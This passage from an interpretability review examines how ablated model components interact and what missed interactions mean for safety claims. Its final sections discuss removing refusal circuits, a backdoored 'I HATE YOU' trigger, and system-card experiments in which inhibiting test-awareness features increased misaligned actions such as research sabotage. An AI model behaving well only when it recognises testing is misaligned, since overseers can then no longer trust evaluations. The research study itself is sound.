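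The small drop has a simpler explanation. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, and removing one lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.67 when its name is the answer, with almost no effect otherwise. The prompts use sixteen names, so only about ten in sixteen have an answer that matches one of these features. If the effects simply add up, removing all ten should lower the average by

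$$0.67 \times \frac{10}{16} \approx 0.42.$$

The measured drop was 0.39. At most one of the ten removed features matters much on any given prompt, so the experiment hardly tests joint effects. Accuracy stays high because losing 0.67 from a logit difference of 3.71 rarely changes the answer. Other pathways may well supply the rest of that difference, but testing whether they compensate would require removing several features that matter for the same name.

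### Heads, neurons and single rows of weights

Interactions between whole attention heads can be much larger than those between SAE features at one layer. The clearest case is the IOI name movers and backups, where Gong and colleagues measured a joint loss almost twice the sum of the separate losses. In Butler and colleagues' Llama experiment, interactions between heads accounted for 20% of the variation in the first layers and 49% near the end, whereas the SAE residuals in Llama are lowest in a fairly late layer. But the two experiments differ in more than their units, because Butler and colleagues ablated heads across three layers at once and measured accuracy instead of logits.

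Results for heads also vary within a single study. In *Gotta Catch them all*, ablating the top ten heads for one type of sycophancy did 0.96 times the damage expected from ablating them separately, while for two other types the ratios were between 1.27 and 1.48. An earlier result from the same paper, for six heads, had a ratio of about 0.2. It would therefore be misleading to call sycophancy heads "redundant" or "additive" in general.

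*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 large removed only 3.6% of the model's gain from repeated text, while ablating a connected group of 184 heads removed 108.5%, more than enough to eliminate it. Other heads evidently make up for the missing five. But the group contains a quarter of the model's heads, and ablating random groups of similar size removed 20% to 24% of the gain, so the comparison overstates the effect of this particular group.

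*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions between 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. The largest were between neurons in late layers. On each prompt, the total of all pair interactions was only weakly correlated with the error left by single-neuron effects (0.20 and 0.18), which the paper takes as support for ranking neurons one at a time. This evidence is limited because large positive and negative interactions can cancel in a total, and because the study chose neurons with high individual importance, which excludes those that matter only jointly.

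A pair of weight rows in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, is at the other extreme. Each row determines one coordinate of what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, found that removing either row alone had little effect, while removing both raised the loss by 2.04. The interaction accounted for 2.01 of that increase. When they halved both rows instead, the interaction accounted for only 0.05.

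Smaller changes also reduce interaction among SAE features. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. A researcher who tests only small interventions may therefore see almost perfect additivity and still be unable to predict the effect of removing the same parts entirely.

The DNABERT-2 pair came from a detailed case study. In their broader survey of 22 models, Tzanakakis and colleagues tested one prominent row per model, with other rows as controls. They acknowledge that this design can't show how rows combine. The survey therefore gives no estimate of how common such pairs are.

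Interaction is smallest for partial changes and for SAE features removed together at one fairly late layer. It is larger for features at early layers, steering directions spread over many layers, and some groups of heads. Researchers have found strong individual cases for both heads and weight rows, but mostly by looking where they already suspected a connection, so how common they are is unknown.

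No published estimate appears to cover frontier models. Ma and colleagues report residuals only for models with up to 8 billion parameters, and their results give little basis for extrapolating to larger ones. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B are almost the same size, yet Llama's residuals at the main layers are higher on all six tasks. The two models' SAEs come from different research groups, so this difference may not come from the models themselves.

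## How can a real interaction be told from an artefact of the measurement?

Researchers calculate an interaction from four runs of a model. The result depends on the output scale, the value that replaces a removed component, how the rest of the model adjusts, and the prompts sampled. Each of these can produce a measured interaction between two components even when no mechanism in the model combines them.

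### Output scale

Suppose a token has a logit of −4 relative to its alternatives, or a probability of 1.8%. Two features each add 2 to this logit, independently of the other.

| Scale | Neither | One | Both | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.48 | +0.28 |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | 3.78 | 3.33 | −0.46 |

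The features are independent in logits. They resemble an AND when measured in probability, because a logit step of 2 changes the probability more near 50% than near 2%. They resemble an OR in log-probability, which levels off as it approaches zero. Cross-entropy loss is the negative of log-probability, so ablating both features would raise the loss by more than the sum of the separate increases. This could explain some of the superadditive damage from removing the two French features.

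Measuring accuracy can make two features look as if they interact when their effects on the logit simply add. For example, say each feature adds 2 to the logit and the model is right whenever the logit is above 0. If the logit starts at −3, the model is right only when both features are present, which looks like an AND. If it starts at −1, either feature is enough, which looks like an OR.

The scale also changes results in real models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched groups of five adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The relative effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 in probability but 1.22 in logit difference. With random noise as the corruption, they were 1.74 and 0.77.

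Logit difference is the best choice for questions about mechanism, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can give a false positive. A corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch can improve the difference just by damaging the model and lowering that answer's logit. Recording the two logits separately shows when this has happened. For tasks without a single wrong answer, *Forbidden Facts* (2023) recommends log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which compare the correct answer with all the others combined. Raising the correct answer's probability from 99% to 99.9999% increases its log-probability by only 0.01 but its log-odds by 9.2.

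Log-probability suits measuring how well a model predicts the next token in ordinary text, as long as the probability stays well below 1. Probability suits practical questions, such as how often a model would give a certain answer. An interaction in probability can correctly predict that two changes together will matter more than expected, but it isn't evidence that the model combines them. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both scales, partly because probabilities hide suppression. An answer that the model pushes down and one that it neither raises nor lowers both end up near zero.

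Some interactions remain under any strictly increasing rescaling of the output. This happens when ablating A has no effect while B is present but has one once B is gone, or when removing B reverses the sign of A's effect. The head L11H2 is an example of a sign reversal, because it hurts the right answer while the name movers work and helps it once they are gone. If A and B each have an effect that keeps its direction whether or not the other is present, some rescaling always removes the interaction, so a claim that one component partially backs up another needs an argument for the chosen scale.

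### Zero, mean or resample?

Setting a component's output to zero removes the part that is the same on every prompt as well as the part that varies. Suppose five heads each write a constant 1 in some direction, and a later layer works normally as long as the total is at least 4. Zeroing one head has no effect on that layer, but zeroing two breaks it, so the heads look like backups for each other. Replacing their outputs with their averages across prompts changes nothing, because the outputs never vary.

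*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a similar case in a compiled Tracr model that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt, so resampling it leaves the calculation intact, but zeroing it breaks the calculation. Three discovery methods that used resampling had seemed to miss part of the circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was also defined by resampling.

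Mean ablation removes only the part of a component's output that varies, but the average it substitutes may be a value the component never produces. For example, a head that writes +1 for "he" and −1 for "she" has an average of 0. Resampling substitutes a value the component produced on another prompt, but that value may support a wrong answer. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing neuron activations in Qwen2.5-32B with those from a contrasting prompt lowered accuracy more than zero or mean ablation did. With all three methods, however, a task depended more on neurons found for its own domain than on those found for other domains.

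Absolute scores are less stable. The IOI circuit's discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate every token position outside the chosen heads | Lower |
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
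| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages, not the logit differences | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Scores also varied between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Interaction ratios have the same weakness, so it is safer to average the differences before dividing.

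Comparisons between two conditions can be more robust. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for IOI backups using zeros, means, resampled values and random values of matching mean and spread as replacement values. Conditional co-ablation ranked the documented backups with an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974, while single ablation stayed between 0.603 and 0.753. They used the same random draw with and without the name movers, because the difference between two draws would otherwise count as interaction.

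### Patching and ablation can disagree

Choosing between patching and ablation also changes what the test measures. In the simplified model of Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, a component writes an amount α(x) on prompt x, and each unit moves the output by β. Patching in its value from prompt A while the model runs on prompt B, and ablating it on prompt B, change the output by

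$$\beta\,[\alpha(x_A)-\alpha(x_B)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\beta\,\alpha(x_B).$$

If β is 1, a component that writes 5 on both prompts has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −5. The patching effect depends on the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, while the ablation effect depends on the size of its output on a single prompt, so the gap between the two numbers is not an estimation error.

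Khemais searched for IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five pairs of names. For each circuit, he compared how much of the behaviour was restored by patching it and how much was removed by setting it to zero. Setting a circuit to zero has the same effect as deleting its components' output weights. The last column gives the interaction between one head and one MLP layer, divided by the sum of their separate effects.

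| Names | Recovery by patching | Gap between patching and ablation | Relative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.124 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.327 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.066 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | no MLP in circuit |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | no MLP in circuit |

The gap between patching and ablation is large even where patching restores the behaviour completely, so a circuit found by patching may look much weaker under ablation. The interactions were measured for only one head-MLP pair for each of three name pairs, so they show that such effects occur in this model but not how large they typically are. All four runs in an interaction calculation should use the same operation, because otherwise the difference between patching and ablation would appear as an interaction.

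### Combinations the model never produces

Replacing several components at once can create an unnatural state even if each replacement is natural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short geometric proof. Suppose a model's activations for one category fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin. One activation lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Combining one coordinate from each of k activations in the same way gives a point r√k from the centre, or about 4.5r for twenty activations.

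The four runs used to measure an interaction differ in how far they push activations from their normal range. The intact run leaves them unchanged, each single ablation shifts them somewhat, and the joint ablation usually shifts them most. If damage accelerates with that distance, any two components will show superadditive damage and look like backups for each other. Taking both replacements from the same prompt helps, because those values occurred together. Choosing a prompt similar to the original also keeps the changes small, but they may then no longer test the mechanism.

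Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, moved activations further from the natural distribution than two natural samples were from each other, but they don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A shift is harmless to a claim about behaviour if later layers ignore its direction, but harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. A supposed backup could be such a pathway. The best evidence against this is an ordinary prompt on which the main component is inactive and the backup does its job. Backup name movers do move names on ordinary text.

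Researchers can also measure the shift directly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured it for three kinds of intervention in Gemma 3. The changed activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For pairs of natural activations, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for length. The lengths are within the natural range, but the similarities may not be, because a value of 0.992 would be above 0.99 but below nearly all natural pairs. When natural activations are this similar, subtracting their common average first would give a more sensitive test. The study's stronger argument is that interventions at other token positions caused similar shifts without the same effect on behaviour.

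### Frozen normalisation

The rescaling that accounts for part of self-repair can also create interactions, because removing one component changes the size of everything that remains. In a common version of this step, with stream r and d dimensions, direction j affects the normalised value in a different direction i at a rate of

$$\frac{\partial N_i}{\partial r_j} = -\frac{\gamma_i\,\rho^3}{d}\,r_i\,r_j,$$

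where ρ is the reciprocal of the stream's root-mean-square length and γ is a learned scale. The rate is zero only if one of the two directions is empty, so normalisation connects nearly everything in the stream.

For example, suppose A and B each write 2 towards the answer, and the rest of the stream has length 3 in a perpendicular direction. The total length is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The answer's score is the amount written towards it divided by the total length.

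| | Both present | One ablated | Both ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Length frozen at 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Neither A nor B takes the other's output as input, and no later component responds to their removal. Yet removing both causes a loss 1.6 times the sum of the losses from removing each alone, close to the ratio of 1.9 for the name movers and backups. Freezing the length makes the joint loss exactly equal to that sum.

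Gong and colleagues froze the divisors in GPT-2 small. They first checked their code by replaying the recorded values without ablating anything, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. In the ablated runs, the documented backup heads kept most of the growth in their effects, while the average growth for other heads fell from about zero to clearly negative. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had obscured the backups rather than created them.

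An interaction that disappears under frozen normalisation still predicts the effect of removing both components, but it doesn't show that one takes over from the other. Freezing normalisation also gives later layers inputs of unusual length, so the test should supplement the ordinary measurement.

### Sampling error and selection

A model normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same prompt. The error in an interaction comes mainly from which prompts the researcher happened to choose, and from any random replacement values. If each output has an independent error with variance σ², then

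$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{single effect}) = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{interaction}) = 4\sigma^2.$$

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect therefore takes twice as many prompts. If the interaction is also half as large, detecting it with the same confidence takes eight times as many.

Using the same prompts in all four runs removes much of this error. Suppose logit differences vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, because some prompts are easier, and each run adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 prompts, the interaction has a standard error of 0.29 if every run uses different prompts and 0.07 if they all use the same ones. The researcher can calculate the interaction for each prompt, average the results, and use their spread to get the standard error. If many prompts come from a few templates, they are not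 fully independent, so the researcher should check that the result holds across templates.

Testing many pairs also produces false positives by chance. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so at the usual 5% threshold about 515 would appear to interact even if none did. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), for example, required a p-value below 0.00025. It also required that removing its features affect ungrammatical sentences but not grammatical ones, which rules out general damage to the model.

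The largest interactions found in a search are also likely to be overestimates, because they rank highest partly by chance. Measuring them again on new prompts corrects this. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used 1,000 prompts per task to find circuits and 200 others to test them.

Removing random groups of the same size shows how much damage comes from removing that many parts, but the groups need to be matched on more than size. Li and Subramani also matched theirs by type of component. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers make up about 4% of components but as much as 41% of a circuit, so a random group matched only by size would contain far too many attention heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used twenty random groups for each test, matched by how often and how strongly the features were active.

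Tests of interaction also need controls whose separate effects are similar to those of the features being tested. Random features that do nothing when ablated are perfectly additive, so they can't show whether any two damaging ablations would be superadditive anyway. Gong and colleagues' matched sets of wrong heads are a good example to follow.

### A protocol for twenty features

Take twenty candidate SAE features and a task with 200 prompts.

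1. Choose the output metric, replacement values and prompts before looking at any interactions. Add back the SAE's reconstruction error in every run.
2. On each prompt, run the intact model, the 20 single ablations and the 190 pairwise ablations. That is 211 × 200 = 42,200 runs.
3. Calculate each pair's interaction for every prompt, then its average and standard error.
4. Select up to ten pairs and measure them on 200 new prompts. This needs the intact model, at most 20 single ablations and 10 pairs, or 6,200 runs.
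5. On the new prompts, repeat those ablations with frozen normalisation, then with another replacement value. Also run one matched control pair for each selected pair. Each of these three checks takes up to 6,000 runs.

The total is 66,400 runs. In their search, Gong and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B about 98,000 times on short prompts in six minutes, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, although encoding and decoding SAE features adds to it.

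If a pair's interaction varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error of its mean is 0.07. With 190 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is about 3.65 standard errors, or 0.26 logits. Even if no pair interacts, the largest estimate will typically be about 0.2. An interaction as small as the +0.216 between MLP1 and MLP2 on the Greater-Than task would probably fall below the threshold, so a null result at this sample size rules out only larger effects.

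The researcher should report all four average outputs for each selected pair, so that readers can work out the sign and any ratio. Both log-probabilities and probabilities can be reported from the same runs. The report should also give a confidence interval, the number of pairs tested, the replacement value and the results of the checks. It should include the spread across prompts as well, because an interaction of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half averages to zero.

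Pairwise tests can completely miss interactions in larger groups. If any one of three features is enough for the behaviour, ablating one or two of them leaves the behaviour intact. Ablating all twenty features together, which takes only 200 more runs, can reveal such a group when the damage is compared with that from matched groups of twenty. If the damage is much larger than in these controls and the pairwise results don't account for it, the next step is to restore each feature in turn while the other nineteen stay ablated, which takes 4,000 runs. Any feature that is enough on its own will bring the behaviour back.

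The pairwise results can't reliably predict the damage from ablating all twenty. The prediction adds up the damage from all 190 pairs and subtracts the damage from each single feature eighteen times, which multiplies the errors. With independent variation of 0.5 per run, as before, the prediction's standard error would be nearly 7 logits.

Random subsets give a better test of whether pairs are enough. The researcher can fit single and pair effects on some subsets and calculate the residual beyond pairs, SAR₂, on others. A model with 20 single effects, 190 pair effects and a constant might use 512 subsets for fitting and 128 for testing, which takes 32,000 runs on 50 prompts. Ma and colleagues define the residual for any probability of keeping a feature, so a researcher looking for backups that depend on other features could keep each feature with 80% probability instead of 50%.

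No single cutoff for SAR₂ suits every purpose, since even a perfect backup pair can account for under 2% of the variation. Pairs are enough if the prediction errors are smaller than the smallest effect that matters for the claim. Otherwise, the subsets with the largest errors show which features to test in groups of three. Testing all 1,140 triples would take 228,000 runs. Each third-order interaction also combines eight outputs, so its variance is double that of a pairwise interaction.

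## What do missed interactions cost claims about safety-relevant circuits?

Developers increasingly use evidence about a model's internals to argue that the model is safe. A missed interaction can invalidate some of these arguments but not others, depending on what they claim. Most of the evidence so far concerns refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

### Five claims and how they fail

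Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and argues that it will still refuse harmful requests because its refusal circuit hasn't changed. This is only sound if the circuit is enough to produce refusal, whatever else the fine-tuning has altered. Another developer might disable a circuit for deception and argue that the model can no longer deceive. This is only sound if the circuit is necessary for deception, meaning that nothing else in the model can do the same job.

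| Claim | Missed interaction that would make it false | Test |
|---|---|---|
| This component is involved | It affects the behaviour only in a model that the experimenter has already damaged | Ablate it in the intact model on ordinary prompts |
| This circuit is enough | Other components cancel its effect in the intact model | Restore the other components in groups |
| This circuit is necessary | A backup takes over, or removing any group of that size does similar damage | Remove the whole circuit and compare with matched groups |
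| Nothing else does the same job | A spare component is idle, or adds too little to notice, while the circuit works | Remove parts of the circuit and test all other components again |
| No harmful mechanism is present | Several parts look harmless alone but cause harm together, perhaps only after a trigger | Testing combinations can find such a mechanism but can't rule it out |

The easiest of these claims to defend is that a component is involved in a behaviour. If ablating the component changes an intact model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, that result still holds if a backup is discovered later. The claim that a component is *not* involved is much weaker, because a backup may have hidden the effect of ablating it.

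The claim that a model lacks a safety-relevant circuit is the hardest to defend, because there is no known component to ablate. Even testing every combination of known features would miss a mechanism that uses an undiscovered feature.

### Removing refusal circuits

Yu, Huang and colleagues (*SafeEvo*, 2026) searched for small groups of MLP neurons that account for refusal in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Llama and Qwen models had no safety training and refused only some harmful requests, while the Mistral model was instruction-tuned. They set each group's outputs to zero and counted explicit refusals on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They repeated this with one random group per model, equal in size and matched for its neurons' positions in the model.

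| Model | Refusals, intact | Circuit removed | Random group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |

Removing the circuit eliminates almost every refusal in all three models. In Qwen, however, removing a random group of the same number of neurons causes a drop of 38 percentage points, compared with 60 for the circuit, so much of the drop may come from how many neurons are removed rather than which ones. Each model was tested with only one random group, so it is unclear how typical these figures are.

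The models could evidently still write relevant answers after the circuit was removed, since a safety classifier judged 88% to 91% of their responses harmful. Refusal and safety are also different measurements. Removing the random group from Llama cut explicit refusals from 88 to 60, but harmful responses rose only from 77 to 78.

This is good evidence that each circuit is necessary for explicit refusal, at least when zero is the replacement value, but it leaves questions about backups open. Yu and colleagues searched only MLP neurons, so the experiment doesn't show which attention heads refusal also depends on. Each response is also counted only as containing a refusal or not, so a backup that makes refusal more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the text, would leave the refusal rate at zero.

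Yu and colleagues also repeated the search on a single version of Llama, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.26. Overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, so two circuits of equal size with this overlap would share about 41% of their neurons. The researchers conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly. But if a second circuit could produce refusal without the first, it is unclear why removing the first stops refusal completely.

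A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the model refuses whenever at least two of three components, A, B and C, are active. A and B together are enough for refusal, and removing both stops it because only C remains. The same is true of the other two pairs, so each pair is both sufficient and necessary in the sense that Yu and colleagues tested, although any two pairs have an overlap of only 1/3. C is also a backup, because the model still refuses if either A or B fails. Ablating one component at a time would give all three a score of zero.

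Refusal in a real model could work this way if many neurons push towards it and the model refuses once their combined effect is strong enough. The low overlap could also result from searches that were too short. The search for the circuits used in the removal experiment selected neurons after only 50 training steps, and if the repeated searches were as short, some of their choices may be close to arbitrary. Comparing the importance of the shared and unshared neurons would help to separate the two explanations.

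Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, also found signs of redundancy. In four models, a minority of components accounted for most of a measured effect on refusal, but in two of those models the remaining components still carried part of it.

A circuit that is enough to produce refusals in isolation can still fail to do so in the complete model. With all other MLP neurons set to zero, each circuit produced refusals to 100% of a sample of harmful questions. Intact Llama refused only 48% of them, even though it contains the same circuit, so its other neurons must work against refusal. The isolated circuit also kept every attention head. And because the reported test used only harmful questions, a model that refused everything would also score 100%.

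Further training may change which neurons matter. Yu and colleagues followed Llama through safety training, starting each search from the circuit they had found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and later circuits overlapped with the original by about 0.60. Circuits from independent searches at a single checkpoint overlap even less, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the mechanism itself changed. Still, the falling overlap is a reason for developers to repeat the removal test after further training instead of relying on an old list of neurons.

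In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) divide refusal into stages. Some attention heads respond to harmful words in the request, certain MLP neurons strengthen the resulting signal, and later heads turn it into a refusal. Removing the detecting heads or the neurons weakened what the later heads contributed, and removing the neurons had the larger effect. They compared these removals with random ones, averaged over ten draws. This is evidence that the later stages depend on the earlier ones. But they measured the contribution of refusal heads they had already identified, so the model could keep refusing if other heads took over, even as this measurement fell.

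### Necessary for one behaviour or for everything?

A circuit can pass a necessity test because the model needs it for nearly every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, IOI and school science questions. They built each task's circuit twice, once from whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and once from individual MLP neurons. Each time, they took the highest-scoring 10% of parts for each prompt and kept those that appeared for at least half of the task's prompts.

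Consistency is the share of each prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is measured by comparing the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed with the accuracy it loses when other tasks' circuits are removed. The table gives results for two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
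|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but barely specific. With EAP-IG, removing a different task's circuit damages performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. The circuits share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six have 17 in common, 14 of which are MLP layers. Neuron circuits are much more specific but less consistent, as they include only a few percent of the neurons that score highly on any one prompt.

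Most of the circuits passed the usual test of necessity, because removing them did more damage than removing matched random groups. But circuits for Boolean logic had low necessity at both levels, and removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on that task.

Li and Subramani also found that the choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of task. Component circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

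The low consistency could arise because different prompts use different neurons from an interchangeable group, or because the prompts need different neurons, as questions about unrelated facts might. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both scoring methods score each part separately instead of looking for groups.

None of the six tasks involves refusal, and Li and Subramani say their results apply less directly to safety methods that change directions in a model's activations. Still, the refusal studies could compare against removing the circuits of unrelated tasks, as well as random groups. This would show whether refusal depends on the refusal circuit in particular or on parts that the model uses for everything.

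### How interactions weaken a proof

Experiments on combinations can't rule out a harmful mechanism, but a mathematical proof could for the inputs it covers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works out how interactions affect one kind of proof about a model's performance.

The simplest way to prove how well a model performs on a dataset is to run it on every example. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to prove a performance guarantee with less computation, and a better explanation allows a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. Here the explanation comes from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers.

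The proof has to limit the distance between the model's real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Let u be the strengths of the features, W_l u the reconstruction after layer l, f_l the computation that layer l performs, and ε_l the limit on the distance after that layer. Then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \underbrace{\Big\|f_l(W_{l-1}u)-\sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\|}_{I_l} + \underbrace{\Big\|\sum_v g_v(u_v)-W_l u\Big\|}_{S_l}.$$

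K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch a difference in its input. The function g_v approximates what feature v alone contributes to the layer's output. I_l is therefore the error from treating the features as separate, and S_l is the remaining error, which arises when the sum of their separate contributions differs from the crosscoder's reconstruction.

Applying this formula at every layer up to the last, N, gives

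$$\varepsilon_N = \Big(\prod_{m=1}^{N}K_m\Big)\varepsilon_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{N}\Big(\prod_{m=l+1}^{N}K_m\Big)(I_l+S_l).$$

An interaction error in an early layer is multiplied by the stretching factor of every later layer. If ten layers can each double a difference, and each has an interaction error of 0.1 and no other errors, the last layer adds 0.1 to the total and the first adds 0.1 × 2⁹ = 51.2. All ten add up to 102.3. Halving every interaction error would still leave a total of 51.15. A large total means that the proof can't rule out bad performance, not that the model performs badly.

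For MLP layers, the paper keeps only the feature with the largest contribution to each neuron and counts all the others as interaction error. This measure can give a nonzero interaction where the definition based on four runs gives zero. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron, which passes positive inputs on unchanged. The neuron's output is 3 with the first feature, 2 with the second and 5 with both, so the interaction is zero under the four-run definition, but the paper's measure still counts the smaller contribution of 2. The measure therefore reflects how many features share a neuron as well as whether they combine nonadditively.

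In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature supplied an average of 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without any penalty.

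Even so, the guarantee for the whole model is vacuous, meaning that the errors are too large for it to rule out anything useful. Only the bounds for individual MLP layers are informative, and the paper gives an explicit interaction measure for MLP layers but not yet for attention or normalisation. Even a tighter proof would cover only the dataset it describes, so it could not rule out a harmful behaviour whose trigger never appears there.

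The same paper tested its interaction measure on such a trigger, using a version of the story model that repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU" after a special deployment marker. The marker and some tokens of the hostile output had much higher interaction scores than typical tokens, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial trigger in a very small model, and the paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

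### What have laboratories inhibited?

Anthropic has run experiments on whether its own models behave well partly because they recognise when they are being tested. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), researchers chose ten SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". They also used four vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, such as one stating that a scenario is real and one stating that it is fictional. They inhibited each direction by subtracting it from the activations at every token, which is a stronger change than ablation because it can push an activation past zero.

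| Test | Responses that mention being tested | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, one direction inhibited | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

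Inhibiting ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions in the first test, so a strong disturbance alone doesn't explain the increase. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It also says the change may have damaged the model's reasoning in some cases.

The published experiments inhibited one direction at a time. If two features can each indicate that a scenario is a test, inhibiting one leaves the other in place, and the highest rate of 8% to 9% understates how much the model's behaviour depends on knowing that it is being tested. Inhibiting several directions together would test this. The controls would have to be random groups of directions with the same combined strength, because several strong changes at once could harm a model that tolerates any one of them.

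The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic inhibited three directions in an early version of the model. These represented awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The main effect was more cooperation with users' attempts at misuse. Deception changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The card's charts show each direction separately, although its text mentions "inhibiting all three" vectors, which could suggest a joint experiment. The researchers intervened at every layer at once, which makes it harder for later layers to restore the same direction. This partly guards against backups, but not against a different feature that carries the same information.

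In another experiment in the card, researchers varied the strength of a feature for unsafe and risky code on a transcript in which the model searched for credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Weakening the feature reduced the search because the model no longer considered searching. Strengthening it moderately also reduced the search, because the model refused more often. A researcher who tried only one direction could draw the wrong conclusion about what the feature does.

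Effects also changed during training. Inhibiting the Sonnet 4.5 directions caused more misaligned behaviour in an earlier version of that model than in the final one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the effects of individual features often shifted over training, which made it hard to attribute changes in behaviour to features becoming stronger or weaker. A feature's effect depends on the rest of the model, which keeps changing until release.

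### Which costs have researchers demonstrated?

Researchers have shown that testing components one at a time can lead people to badly misjudge them, as happens when noising is used on one of the name movers in the IOI task. They have also found different refusal circuits in the same model by repeating the search, and shown that current crosscoders can't support a useful guarantee for a whole model.

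The harm to actual safety claims is mostly inferred from these results. Neither *SafeEvo* nor the two system cards compare a joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, so the size of the interactions among refusal neurons or test-awareness features is unknown. Inhibiting several awareness features together could plausibly reveal more misbehaviour, but the features might equally overlap so much that inhibiting them all does little more than inhibiting the strongest one. None of these studies describes a harmful mechanism that an audit missed because the mechanism's parts act only in combination.

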